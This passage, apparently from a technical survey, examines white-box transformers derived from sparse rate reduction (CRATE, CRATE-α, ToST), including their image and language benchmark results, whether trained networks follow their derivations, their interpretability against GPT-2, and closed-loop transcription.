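Each layer in the derivation projects the tokens onto subspaces, averages similar ones, projects them back, then applies a dictionary and sets negative values to zero. The derivation specifies these operations but not the values of the subspace bases $U_k$ or the dictionary $D$. Training sets these separately for every layer by backpropagation, which in image classification reduces cross-entropy on labelled photographs. Training therefore still depends on labels, which the sparse rate reduction objective leaves out. Buchanan and colleagues describe a clear separation between forward optimisation of the tokens and backward learning of the parameters.

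The separation isn't complete, because the subspaces are part of $R^c$. When training adjusts a layer's $U_k$, it also changes the quantity that the layer is supposed to lower, and each layer has its own version of that quantity. In ReduNet, by contrast, the data and labels fixed both the objective and the operators' values.

People choose the number of layers, the number of heads, the width, $\eta$ and $\lambda$. Some of these choices affect accuracy substantially. For example, raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered CRATE-Base's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 70.8% to 66.7%.

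The network that Yu and colleagues trained also departs from their own formulas:

- The skip connection passes on the whole token instead of the fraction $1 - h\beta$. In the example with three tokens, the first two then move to 2.93 and 2.41, so both grow instead of closing up.
- A freely learned matrix $W$ replaces the matrices $U_k$ that project the result of each head back. In the derivation, a head that reads from a subspace can only write to the same subspace. With $W$ it can write anywhere and with either sign.
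- Each block begins by normalising the tokens, with a learned scale and offset.
- No operation is designed to increase $R$, although $R$ is the term that should keep the tokens from collapsing together.

Yu and colleagues introduced $W$ for ease of implementation, but it also raises accuracy. CRATE-Base reached 63.3% on ImageNet with the attention block exactly as derived, 7.5 points less than with $W$. The strict version of the second half-step, from the appendix, reached 68.6%. The accuracy usually quoted for CRATE therefore comes from a network that is only partly derived, and whose attention step can even work against its objective, as the next section explains.

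### Image results

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary vision transformers (ViTs) on ImageNet. The results were:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4% |

"White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction" emphasises that CRATE-Base comes within two points of the accuracy of a ViT with a similar number of parameters. This is a big advance on ReduNet's results with handwritten digits. However, the smallest ViT in the paper's table did better than the largest CRATE, which has more than thirteen times as many parameters. CRATE-Large has more than three times as many parameters as CRATE-Base but is only half a point more accurate.

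After further training on smaller datasets, CRATE-Base was usually close to ViT-Small in accuracy. It reached 96.8% on CIFAR-10, against 97.2% for ViT-Small, and 88.7% on a dataset of flower images, against 88.5%. On photographs of pets it was 3.3 points behind.

In a longer paper with the same main title, Yu and colleagues extended the approach beyond classification. They derived a decoder of the same form, which turns features back into data, and trained versions of CRATE to fill in missing parts of images and to model text.

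### A wider dictionary: CRATE-α

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that the small dictionary was limiting CRATE, and redesigned the second half of the layer. They first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and then on the usual ImageNet. Under these conditions a CRATE with patches of 32 × 32 pixels reached 68.5%. They made three changes one after another:

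- They made the dictionary four times wider than the token and took two ISTA steps from zero to find a sparse code $A$. The block outputs $DA$, the reconstruction of the token, instead of the code. This added 5.3 points.
- They used a second, independent dictionary $\hat D$ for the output, which added 2.0 points.
- They added a skip connection around the block, which added 0.7 points.

The resulting network, CRATE-α, reached 76.5%. Yang and colleagues say that it keeps the mathematical interpretability of the original, but each change weakens the derivation. The objective requires the tokens themselves to become sparse, as they do in CRATE, but in CRATE-α only the intermediate code $A$ becomes sparse. $DA$ approximates the token, but the derivation does not determine what $\hat DA$ should be. The block also looks much more like an MLP. Its first ISTA step multiplies the token by a wide matrix,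 subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU, and the block ends with a second matrix and a skip connection.

CRATE-α benefits from size in a way that CRATE does not. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which give more tokens per image, CRATE-α-Base reached 83.2% and CRATE-α-Large 85.1%. Training the large version took about 39,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v3 chips. Training it first with large patches and then with small ones took about 6,100 core-hours and reached 84.2%.

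In the closest comparison with an ordinary network, CRATE-α-Large reached 84.6%, slightly below the 85.2% of a ViT-Large, with similar computation per image and nearly identical speed. However, CRATE-α needs more computation than a ViT of the same width and depth. The base version with 16 × 16 patches processed 233 images per second, against 375 for the ViT, although it has fewer parameters (72 million against 87 million).

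Yang and colleagues also used the networks' features to outline objects in photographs, without training the networks for this task. On a standard precision score from 0 to 100, a ViT got 0.4, CRATE 1.0 and CRATE-α-Large 1.4. The white-box networks scored higher, but all the scores are very low.

Their largest network, CRATE-α-Huge, has 527 million parameters. They trained it on pairs of images and captions. It classified 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, 2.5 points more than the large version. An ordinary ViT of the same size class did better, though they trained it with a somewhat different recipe.

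### ToST: attention without comparing pairs

An attention head compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. CRATE has the same problem. In *Token Statistics Transformer*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) replaced the compression term with an upper bound to derive a different attention operation for their network, ToST. The computation this operation requires grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

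For any matrix $M$ that records how far a set of vectors extends in each direction, and any set $Q$ of perpendicular axes,

$$\log\det(I + cM) \le \sum_i \log\big(1 + c\,(Q^\top MQ)_{ii}\big)$$

The two sides are equal when the axes line up with the directions in which the vectors spread. The right-hand side depends on only one number per axis, the average squared coordinate $s_i$ of the tokens along axis $i$. With $c = 1$, the gradient step on the bound shrinks each token's coordinate along axis $i$ by a fraction proportional to $1/(1 + s_i)$.

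Suppose a group of tokens has an average squared coordinate of 9 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and the constant of proportionality is 1. The step removes 10% of each token's coordinate along the first axis and 91% along the second. It mostly preserves the directions that the group shares and shrinks the rest to near zero. The tokens influence one another only through these averages, so the layer never computes a similarity between two tokens.

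ToST uses a softmax to assign each token to a group. The softmax compares subspaces, as the denoising formula does, so in this respect ToST is closer to the theory than CRATE. But Wu and colleagues derived only the attention half. They kept an ordinary MLP for the other half because it worked better. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small ToST reached 91.2% accuracy with an MLP and 87.4% with CRATE's ISTA block. They also kept the freely learned output matrix and added a normalisation when estimating the groups. Without the normalisation, accuracy fell to 85.2%.

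On ImageNet, ToST-Small reached 77.9% accuracy with 22.6 million parameters, while a ViT with 22.1 million reached 79.8%. ToST-Medium reached 80.3% with 68.1 million parameters, while a ViT with 86.6 million reached 81.8%. On long texts of about 8,000 tokens, ToST took 46% of the time and used 24% of the memory of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. On a set of tasks with long sequences, ToST averaged 59.9 and a standard transformer 59.2, but S4, a network built on a different principle, averaged 84.0.

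The bound is loose whenever the fixed, learned axes do not match the directions in which a particular input varies. *Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (2026) describes a version that tightens it by also tracking how small groups of coordinates vary together. With groups of two, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.42% to 86.81%. On a small text collection, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, fell from 326 to 319. These gains are too small to establish much, since they come from single training runs of small models and the new version took longer to train. The work does show that a derivation can be used to find a specific weak point in a network and a possible repair.

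### Leaving out the second block

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, removed the second half of the layer, leaving only CRATE's attention with a skip connection. They prove that if each token consists of a signal in one of several perpendicular subspaces plus weaker random components in the others, every layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $1 + h\tau$, where $h$ is the step size and $\tau$ is a threshold between one half and one. With $h = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.6$, the ratio grows by 30% per layer and about 23-fold over twelve layers.

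This result depends heavily on the threshold. After the softmax, the operation sets every weight of $\tau$ or less to zero. In the wrong subspace, with high probability, no weight exceeds one half, so the head outputs zero. The noise therefore stays the same while the signal grows. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a softmax without a threshold. They also learned different subspaces for each layer, whereas the theorem assumes that the correct subspaces are known and the same in every layer. The theorem clearly explains how attention could remove noise, but it describes a different operation from the one in their trained networks.

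Their network was first trained on the larger collection, then reached 71.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 22 million parameters. They compare this with 79.5% for a CRATE with 39 million. A second version, with ordinary attention but still no MLP, reached 69.5% with 15 million parameters, compared with 72.4% for a ViT with 22 million.

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that MLPs contribute only marginal gains is hard to accept given the other results. Yang and colleagues gained eight points by making CRATE's second block more like an MLP, and Wu and colleagues lost almost four by replacing an MLP with an ISTA block. Wang and colleagues' own training curves for language models also show that MLPs speed up learning.

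### Language models

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so attention must not use later tokens. The designers of these networks therefore mask later tokens in the attention step or, in ToST, compute the averages only from the text so far. The gradient of $R^c$ with respect to one token depends on all the others, including later ones. With the mask, the layer instead updates each token with an approximate step to lower the coding rate of the text up to that point. Each position therefore has its own objective, and the layer no longer takes a gradient step on a single quantity.

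The usual test is the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues report the figures for CRATE and CRATE-α, and Wu and colleagues those for ToST:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 60 | 3.37 |
| CRATE-α | 57 | 3.28 |
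| CRATE-α | 120 | 3.14 |
| ToST | 110 | 3.20 |
| ToST | 304 | 2.88 |
| ToST | 655 | 2.72 |
| GPT-2 | 124 | 2.85 |

At around 120 million parameters, CRATE-α's loss is 0.29 higher than GPT-2's, so GPT-2 gives the correct token a probability about a third higher on average. Part of this gap may come from shorter training, since Yang and colleagues stopped the larger CRATE-α after 55% of the planned steps and the smaller one after 80%. ToST was still slightly behind GPT-2 with 304 million parameters and overtook it only with 655 million, more than five times as many as GPT-2 has. Wu and colleagues did not tune the training settings for ToST, which may have held it back. They also did not test larger versions of GPT-2, so their finding that ToST improves steadily with size doesn't show whether the gap between the two narrows as both grow.

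Wang and colleagues' attention-only networks allow a comparison between CRATE's single shared matrix and the usual separate matrices for queries, keys and values. When guessing the last word of a passage, the shared-matrix model got 25% right with 102 million parameters and 29% with 182 million. A model with separate matrices and 122 million parameters got 38%, close to GPT-2's 40%. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy or loss for both kinds of model on three other text collections and tasks. The larger shared-matrix model was behind or about level on two of them and had a clearly lower loss on the third, a collection of newspaper text.

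Accuracy usually rose when researchers restored features of the ordinary transformer that the derivation had removed or constrained: the free output matrix, the wide second block with two separate matrices, the MLP in ToST, and separate queries and keys. Most of these changes also add parameters, which might fully explain the gains in some cases. But added parameters can't explain the result on the last-word task, where the model with separate matrices was smaller and still did better. The derivation accounts for the broad plan of a transformer layer, but so far not for several of the details that make transformers work well.

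All these models are small. Yang and colleagues point out that other researchers had already trained a ViT with 22 billion parameters, about forty times as many as CRATE-α-Huge. The largest language model described here from this line of work, ToST, has 655 million parameters, while Kimi K2, an openly available model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Wu and colleagues say that it has not yet been verified whether ToST stays competitive at very large scale.

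## Whether the trained network does what its derivation says

A derived network can give the right answers even if its layers don't do what the derivation says, as the single-variable example showed. A network is faithful if running it improves the objective that researchers derived it from.

A network can be faithful to its derivation in some respects but not others. For example, one block may worsen its own term of the objective even though the layer as a whole improves the objective. A network may also be faithful when its parameters are random but not after training, because training usually minimises a quantity other than the derivation's objective, such as cross-entropy.

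### The term missing from the attention step

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, tested CRATE and found that its attention step, in the simplest version, raises the coding rate $R^c$ that it is supposed to lower. Their explanation starts by writing the rate in terms of eigenvalues:

$$R^c = \sum_k\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lambda_i^k$$

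Here $\lambda_1^k, \lambda_2^k, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues of $I + \beta A_k$, where $A_k$ is the table of similarities between tokens in subspace $k$. An eigenvalue of 1 means that the tokens have no extent in some direction, and larger values mean that they spread further along it. Compressing the tokens therefore means bringing the eigenvalues down towards 1. Close to 1, a Taylor expansion gives

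$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\lambda \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda-1) - \tfrac{1}{4}(\lambda-1)^2$$

The gradient of the first term shrinks every token by the factor $1 - h\beta$, and the gradient of the second produces attention. Yu and colleagues left that factor out of the network they trained. The second term falls as an eigenvalue $\lambda$ moves away from 1, and descending that term alone pushes the eigenvalues up.

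At an eigenvalue of 1.5, the slope of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\lambda$ is 0.333, so a descent step of size 0.1 lowers the eigenvalue to 1.467. The truncated version keeps only the second-order term, whose slope is −0.25, so the same step raises the eigenvalue to 1.525.

Restoring the first-order term helps only for eigenvalues below 2, because the slope of the expansion changes sign there. A step using both terms reduces an eigenvalue of 1.5 to 1.475 but increases an eigenvalue of 3 to 3.05, whereas the exact step reduces 3 to 2.983.

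Hu and colleagues checked this on a stack of 12 attention steps with random subspaces and no other operations. They fed it 196 random tokens of 384 numbers each and compared the rate before and after each step, using the same subspaces. The rate rose at every step. It fell when they used the exact gradient, but rose when they used both terms of the expansion, or the second term alone, with or without the softmax. The failure of the two-term version is unsurprising, because if the token entries had variance one, the eigenvalues above 1 would initially have been between roughly 40 and 480.

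The softmax keeps the values bounded, so restoring the missing term does more good in the operation that CRATE's formula prescribes. The previous section's three tokens, with coordinates 2, 1.5 and −1 in a single subspace, have a rate of 1.522 bits. With $\beta = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, one step changes it as follows:

| Version of the step | Rate afterwards (bits) |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1.444 |
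| Attention, with the token multiplied by $1 - h\beta$ | 1.517 |
| Attention, with the whole token passed on | 2.052 |
| Whole token passed on, attention subtracted | 0.774 |

The formula as derived lowers the rate slightly here, but not always. If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is halved, the rate rises from 1.98 to 2.53 bits even with the fraction in place. Whether the step raises or lowers the rate depends on $\beta$, which depends on the chosen precision and the number of tokens.

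### Versions that follow the objective more or less closely

The last row of the table corresponds to a network that Hu and colleagues call CRATE-N, for "negative". It subtracts the result of attention from the token, which lowers the eigenvalues. They compared it with CRATE-C, which adds the result and uses the derived output matrix, and with several versions that change the output matrix instead. All had 12 layers and trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch:

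| Version | Output of the attention block | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Derived matrix, added | 3.94 | 76.87% |
| CRATE-Fix | Fixed random matrix | 3.94 | 80.73% |
| CRATE-N | Derived matrix, subtracted | 3.94 | 81.52% |
| CRATE-Identity | No output matrix | 3.94 | 83.18% |
| CRATE-T | Derived matrix, transposed | 3.94 | 85.49% |
| CRATE | Freely learned matrix | 5.71 | 86.67% |

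Reversing the sign raised accuracy by 4.65 points without adding parameters. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 43.40% to 55.11%. These gains are some evidence that following the objective more closely improves accuracy.

The other rows weaken it. A fixed random matrix did almost as well as the corrected sign, and omitting or transposing the matrix did better. None of these changes follows from the derivation. CRATE-C may be a bad arrangement that almost any change improves. CRATE's advantage over CRATE-T is small and may come from its extra parameters.

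The result for CRATE-C does not necessarily carry over to CRATE, because training could make the free output matrix subtract or do something unrelated to the coding rate.

### What happens across the layers and during training

Hu and colleagues measured the whole objective at each layer of CRATE and its C, N and T variants, at different stages of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They reversed its sign, so lower values are better.

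In networks with random parameters, the measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose, even in the versions whose attention step works against the objective. Something else in the layer must compensate, and Hu and colleagues suspect the ReLU in the sparse coding step. Their measure adds the compression term to the penalty on non-zero entries and subtracts the overall rate, so an improvement in the total does not imply that attention compressed anything.

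Training then made the measure worse at every layer in every version, with rare exceptions in the last few layers of CRATE-C. In this respect the objective describes the untrained network better than the trained one. Hu and colleagues propose that the untrained networks compress too much and discard information the task needs, and that training restores it. This is plausible, but it implies that achieving the best value of the objective does not make a network a good classifier.

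Yu and colleagues reported almost the opposite. They measured the compression term after each attention block and the share of non-zero entries after each sparse coding block, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images. In a trained CRATE-Small, both measures mostly fell from layer to layer, although the share of non-zero entries rose in the last layer. Untrained networks did poorly on both, and longer training helped. The learned subspaces were also nearly perpendicular, especially in deeper layers, which supports one of the assumptions behind the attention step.

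The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. A trained network's curve can be higher than an untrained network's at every layer and still slope downwards. The groups also used different datasets, and Hu and colleagues include the overall rate $R$, which Yu and colleagues' two curves leave out. But the groups also describe untrained networks differently, and the differences in measurements and datasets do not obviously explain that.

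Changes in the compression term from one layer to the next are also hard to interpret, because the term is computed with different subspaces at each layer. It may fall because the tokens have become more compact or because the next layer's subspaces fit them better. The clearest check is to measure the term just before and just after an attention block, using the same subspaces. Hu and colleagues did this for their stack of random attention steps. The same measurement in a trained CRATE, with its free output matrix, would be much better evidence of whether the attention block does what its derivation says.

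### Whether the objective predicts performance

An objective could still be useful if networks that score well on it generalise better. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, learning rate, width, CRATE version and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). They trained each model until its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01, then recorded the generalisation gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on training data.

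They measured the association with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. For models with a width of 384, the sparse rate reduction measure had a $\tau$ of 0.445, which means that it ranked about 72% of pairs correctly. For a width of 768, its $\tau$ was 0.407. Both were the highest overall values among more than 20 measures, though at the smaller width the inverse of the classifier's margin was close behind at 0.415. At the larger width, a measure of how flat the loss is around the trained parameters did better when only the version of CRATE varied.

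This association is real, and somewhat surprising given what training does to the measure. The two findings are compatible because one follows a single network over time and the other compares finished networks. But Hu and colleagues sometimes describe the coefficient as evidence of a causal relationship, which it cannot establish, because whatever makes a model generalise may also give it a better score.

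They came closer to a causal test by adding the measure for the last layer to the training loss. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.74 points for CRATE-C but only 0.12 for CRATE. Applying the measure to a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered accuracy in all four versions, by 1.31 points for CRATE. If the objective were the main reason for the network's performance, optimising it directly would probably have helped more.

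Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and that the conclusions apply only to the CRATE family. The measure isn't properly defined for an ordinary transformer, whose queries, keys and values come from separate matrices. They also consider it a problem that CRATE-N, the more faithful version, performs worse than CRATE-T.

### Whether later derivations repair the step

Several later derivations keep the approximation that caused the problem. *Towards White-Box Deep Wireless Sensing* (2025) extends CRATE to complex-valued radio signals and again approximates the gradient with the truncated series. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026) summarises CRATE by equating the gradient of the compression term with the attention operator, which leaves out the shrinking term and the minus sign. Under that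 equation, gradient descent would subtract attention, as CRATE-N does.

In their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues keep the fraction $1 - h\beta$, including in their version for text. They acknowledge that the series gets worse as the number of tokens grows, because the similarity matrix can grow without limit and the true gradient does not, and they present the softmax as a practical fix. Their formula avoids the most obvious error, but it can still raise the rate, as the example with $\beta = 2$ shows.

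ToST makes a more thorough repair. It subtracts an exact gradient step on an upper bound of the rate, so it has no series to truncate. The true rate also falls if every token belongs to exactly one group, the groups and axes stay fixed, and the step is small, because the step then only shrinks each group's coordinates.

The guarantee is weaker for the network people train in practice. ToST gives each token a degree of membership in each group and recalculates these memberships at each layer. *Structured Token Statistics Transformer* points out that the gradient treats the memberships as constant even though they depend on the tokens. It adds that lowering an upper bound on the rate does not necessarily lower the rate itself unless the two are equal at the starting point. In practice, ToST also uses an independent output matrix, which removes some of the guarantees. The paper does not claim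 that separately learned layers, with normalisation and an MLP between the attention steps, descend a single shared objective. The step now has the right sign, but whether the trained network follows its derivation still has to be measured.

### Several objectives for one form

Even if a trained network did exactly what its derivation says, that would not show that its designers had found the right objective, because other objectives may lead to the same operations. Hu and colleagues cite two attempts to relate transformers to an energy function, a quantity the layers are supposed to lower: *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* by Yongyi Yang, David Wipf and colleagues (2022), and *Energy Transformer* by Hoover and colleagues (2023).

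A small calculation shows how an energy can produce attention. Let a token have a single coordinate $z$, hold the tokens it attends to fixed at $k_1, k_2, \ldots$, and define

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - \log\sum_j e^{k_j z}$$

The energy is low when $z$ matches some of the $k_j$ well without becoming too large. A gradient step of size $h$ replaces $z$ with

$$(1-h)\,z + h\sum_j w_j k_j, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}(k_1z,\, k_2z, \ldots)$$

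For $\beta = 1$ this is CRATE's attention formula. With the fixed tokens at 2, 1.5 and −1, a step of 0.5 moves $z$ from 2 to 1.93, as it did in the derivation from coding rates. The energy falls from −2.315 to −2.323. Nothing in $E$ counts bits, and other researchers interpret the same operation as retrieval from a memory. (When all the tokens move at once, each is also one of the $k_j$ for the others, and the gradient of their total energy has further terms.)

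An objective is unsurprising here, because an update is a gradient step on some function whenever the matrix of its partial derivatives is symmetric. Sharing one matrix between queries, keys, values and output gives attention this symmetry as long as the other tokens stay fixed. Ordinary transformers use separate matrices, which often work better but generally break the symmetry. Their attention is then not a plain gradient step on any function.

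One objective can also lead to different architectures. Rate reduction leads to CRATE's attention under one approximation and to ToST's under another. Yu and colleagues say that one could replace any part of CRATE with another that serves the same conceptual role and get a different white-box network. They also note that their objective can be read as an energy, though a different one from $E$.

When several objectives give the same form, a derivation from one of them shows that the form is a reasonable way to pursue that objective, given the assumptions. It also explains what the derivations have in common, in this case that moving each token towards a weighted average of similar tokens tends to bring out shared structure. It does not show that the network works because of that objective.

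Reversing the sign of attention helps decide between the objectives because they lead to different predictions. In the example with three tokens, it lowers the coding rate from 1.522 to 0.774 bits but raises the first token's energy from −2.315 to −2.054. CRATE-N's lead over CRATE-C therefore favours the coding rate over this particular energy. However, the success of CRATE-T and CRATE-Identity is evidence against either objective being the full explanation.

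### The information bottleneck as a precedent

A similar dispute arose earlier over the information bottleneck, which Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed as an account of deep learning. In this theory, a good representation keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) then reported that networks first fit the data and later compress their representations, and linked this compression to good generalisation.

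Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that the compression phase depended mainly on the network's non-linear function. It appeared with tanh, which flattens out at both ends, so large inputs give almost identical outputs. A method that estimates information by sorting outputs into bins then records a loss of information. They did not find the phase with ReLU, which flattens out at only one end. Some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising well, so compression did not work as the general explanation its supporters had proposed. The idea still had some use, because hidden layers could compress the parts of the input that were irrelevant to the task.

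The information bottleneck was a theory about existing networks, whereas CRATE's designers built their network around the objective, so the comparison is inexact and CRATE should be the easier case. But in CRATE, too, a simple non-linear function may be producing an effect that the theory attributes to something else. Comparing otherwise identical networks with different non-linear functions would help separate the ReLU's contribution from the attention step's.

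### Whether CRATE is easier to interpret

A derivation might also be useful if it made the parts of a trained network easier to understand. Yu and colleagues tested this for images by examining CRATE's attention maps, which show the patches that a head weights most heavily. After ordinary classification training, the maps often outlined the main object in a photograph, while those of a similarly trained ViT did not. Ordinary ViTs trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, had already produced such maps, so the derived form makes them easier to obtain but isn't necessary.

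*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) compared CRATE with GPT-2-style networks of 1 to 12 layers, both trained on the Pile, a large text collection. Bai and Ma made CRATE's dictionary four times wider so that each layer had as many units (single numbers in the layer's intermediate output) as GPT-2's MLP.

They scored the units automatically. One language model reads passages marked with a unit's values and writes an explanation of what the unit responds to. Another model uses only this explanation to predict the unit's values on text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, averaged over the units. One of OpenAI's two versions of the test mixes random passages with passages to which the unit responds strongly, and the other uses only random passages. Anthropic's version uses much shorter passages.

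| Layers | Mixed passages: CRATE / GPT-2 | Random passages: CRATE / GPT-2 | Short passages: CRATE / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

CRATE scored higher than the standard network on all three tests at every size except the one-layer model, where it scored lower on all three. With 12 layers, it had a clear lead only on random passages. The scores appear to be correlations multiplied by 100, in which case the explanations predict very little of what a typical unit does in either network. CRATE's advantage also shrank between 6 and 12 layers, which gives little reason for confidence that it would hold in much larger models.

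CRATE predicts the next token less accurately than GPT-2, so Bai and Ma considered whether its units are simpler only because it is a weaker language model. A half-trained CRATE had lower interpretability scores than the finished one, so poor performance alone does not seem to raise the scores. They also compared a 12-layer CRATE with a 6-layer GPT-2, each with about 81 million parameters, and CRATE scored higher on all three tests.

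Interpreting a network after training remains a strong competitor. Bai and Ma trained sparse autoencoders on the GPT-2 networks with one to three layers. The autoencoders' units scored higher than CRATE's on short passages, but on longer ones they scored below CRATE's and about the same as GPT-2's own units. Training an autoencoder took between four hours and a day per layer, and it reconstructed the network's activity imperfectly. CRATE avoids both problems because its units are part of the network, so a researcher can switch one on and directly observe the effect on the next token. However, training an autoencoder on CRATE raised the short-passage score by 34.8 points, nearly as much as the 38.1-point gain for GPT-2. Building sparse coding into the network therefore removed little of the benefit of adding an autoencoder on that test.

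These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the coding rate objective. CRATE also differs from GPT-2 in its shared attention matrix, its sparse coding block, the position of a skip connection and its use of ReLU, which sets many units to exactly zero. An ordinary transformer with ReLU and a penalty on active units might gain as much. Without that control, Bai and Ma's results are stronger evidence for building sparsity into a network than for the derivation that led CRATE's designers to do so.

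## Memory in the weights and closed-loop learning

A network's weights are a form of memory because they retain what it has learned after the training data are gone. Buchanan and colleagues' textbook uses "memory" more narrowly, to mean a learned representation of how data are distributed that a system can use and correct. *Incremental Learning of Structured Memory via Closed-Loop Transcription* (Tong, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes such a memory for images. It consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers (its features, or code), a decoder, which turns a code back into an image, and the codes themselves. A system with this memory can both recognise a ship and produce a picture of one. The next section covers the separate problem of keeping track of the text or image currently being processed.

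### Why a fixed network cannot revise itself

After training, a feedforward network applies the same function to every input. A network trained only on daytime photographs may misclassify one taken at night, and it cannot detect the mistake because it never compares its output with anything. Ma and colleagues relate this to a lesson from control theory, that an open-loop system, which receives no feedback, cannot correct its own errors or adapt to change. For example, a heater on a timer runs for an hour however cold the day is, because it has no thermostat to measure the temperature and adjust the heating. Ma and colleagues argue that an intelligent system should keep improving its model of the world by checking its predictions against new observations.

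Maximising rate reduction makes the groups distinct, but even when its value is high, the codes may not retain enough information to rebuild the images. Maximising it also tends to spread each group over more dimensions than the group needs. Decoding the codes is a way to look for both problems.

However, feedback only supplies an error signal, which a training procedure must still use to change the weights. Once training stops, the weights of a network trained with feedback stay fixed, as they do in any other network.

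### Encode, decode, encode again

Dai, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction*, introduced the method now called closed-loop transcription. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of images $X$ into codes $Z$.
2. The decoder turns the codes into new images $\hat X$.
3. The same encoder turns the new images into codes $\hat Z$.
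4. The training procedure compares $Z$ with $\hat Z$ and adjusts both networks.

The method compares codes because pixel differences are a poor measure of whether two images look alike. Shifting a photograph slightly to one side can change most of its pixel values without changing what it shows.

To compare the codes, Dai and colleagues treat $Z$ and $\hat Z$ as two groups and compute their rate reduction:

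$$\Delta R(Z,\hat Z) = R(Z\cup\hat Z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(Z)+R(\hat Z)\big)$$

A value of zero means that the codes of the decoded images spread out in the same way as the original codes.

This is a statement about the whole set of codes. Suppose a car has the code (1, 0) and a horse has the code (0, 1), and the loop swaps them. The two sets are identical, so the measure is zero, although both images have come back wrong. Tong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Structured Representations via Closed-Loop Transcription*, point out that, in practice, the method can decode a car as a horse when it treats all the images as one group. They therefore require each image's code to match the code of its own decoded version. Distorted copies of an image again take the place of class labels, and they must have the same code as the original. They report that these additions bring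 classification accuracy close to that of the best methods without labels, for networks of similar size.

If labels are available, Dai and colleagues compare each class separately. This rules out reconstructing a car as a horse, but one ship could still be reconstructed as another. In their experiments, the reconstructions of individual images were mostly recognisable anyway. They say no theory explains why.

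### Why the encoder has to be an opponent

A more basic weakness of the loop is that the encoder may fail to detect the decoder's errors. Suppose all the real data lie on the horizontal axis, and the decoder returns the point (1, 0) as (1, 1). If the encoder keeps only the first coordinate, both points have the code 1 and the loop registers no error. If it also keeps the second coordinate, the codes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their rate reduction is 0.18 bits for a precision of $\epsilon = 1$. Training can then adjust the decoder to remove the difference.

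Dai and colleagues therefore train the two networks against each other, adjusting the encoder to maximize the difference between $Z$ and $\hat Z$ and the decoder to minimize it. This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. In closed-loop transcription, the encoder also serves as the second network.

With labelled classes, the full game is

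$$\max_{f}\,\min_{g}\;\; \Delta R(Z) + \Delta R(\hat Z) + \sum_j \Delta R(Z_j,\hat Z_j)$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $j$ numbers the classes. The first term is the rate reduction objective from the feedforward case. The second term is the same quantity for the decoded images. The decoder lowers it, which discourages the decoder from using more bits than it needs. The third term is the error around the loop. In practice, training alternates between a gradient step that raises the total by changing the encoder and one that lowers it by changing the decoder.

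Using the same encoder twice seems to matter. When Dai and colleagues used a separate network for the second encoding, training on MNIST produced no meaningful images.

### What the proof covers

Pai, Psenka and colleagues (2022), in *Pursuit of a Discriminative Representation for Multiple Subspaces via Sequential Games*, prove that a slightly simpler game, without the second term, has the intended solutions in one case. Each class must lie on its own linear subspace, the subspaces must be independent of one another, and the labels must be known. The encoder and decoder are single matrices, and the code must have enough dimensions for all the classes. The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium: the encoder comes first, and the decoder is the best response to it. Pai and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists and that in every one:

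- The encoder preserves the dimension of each class.
- The codes of different classes lie in perpendicular subspaces.
- For each class, the codes before and after the loop fill the same subspace.

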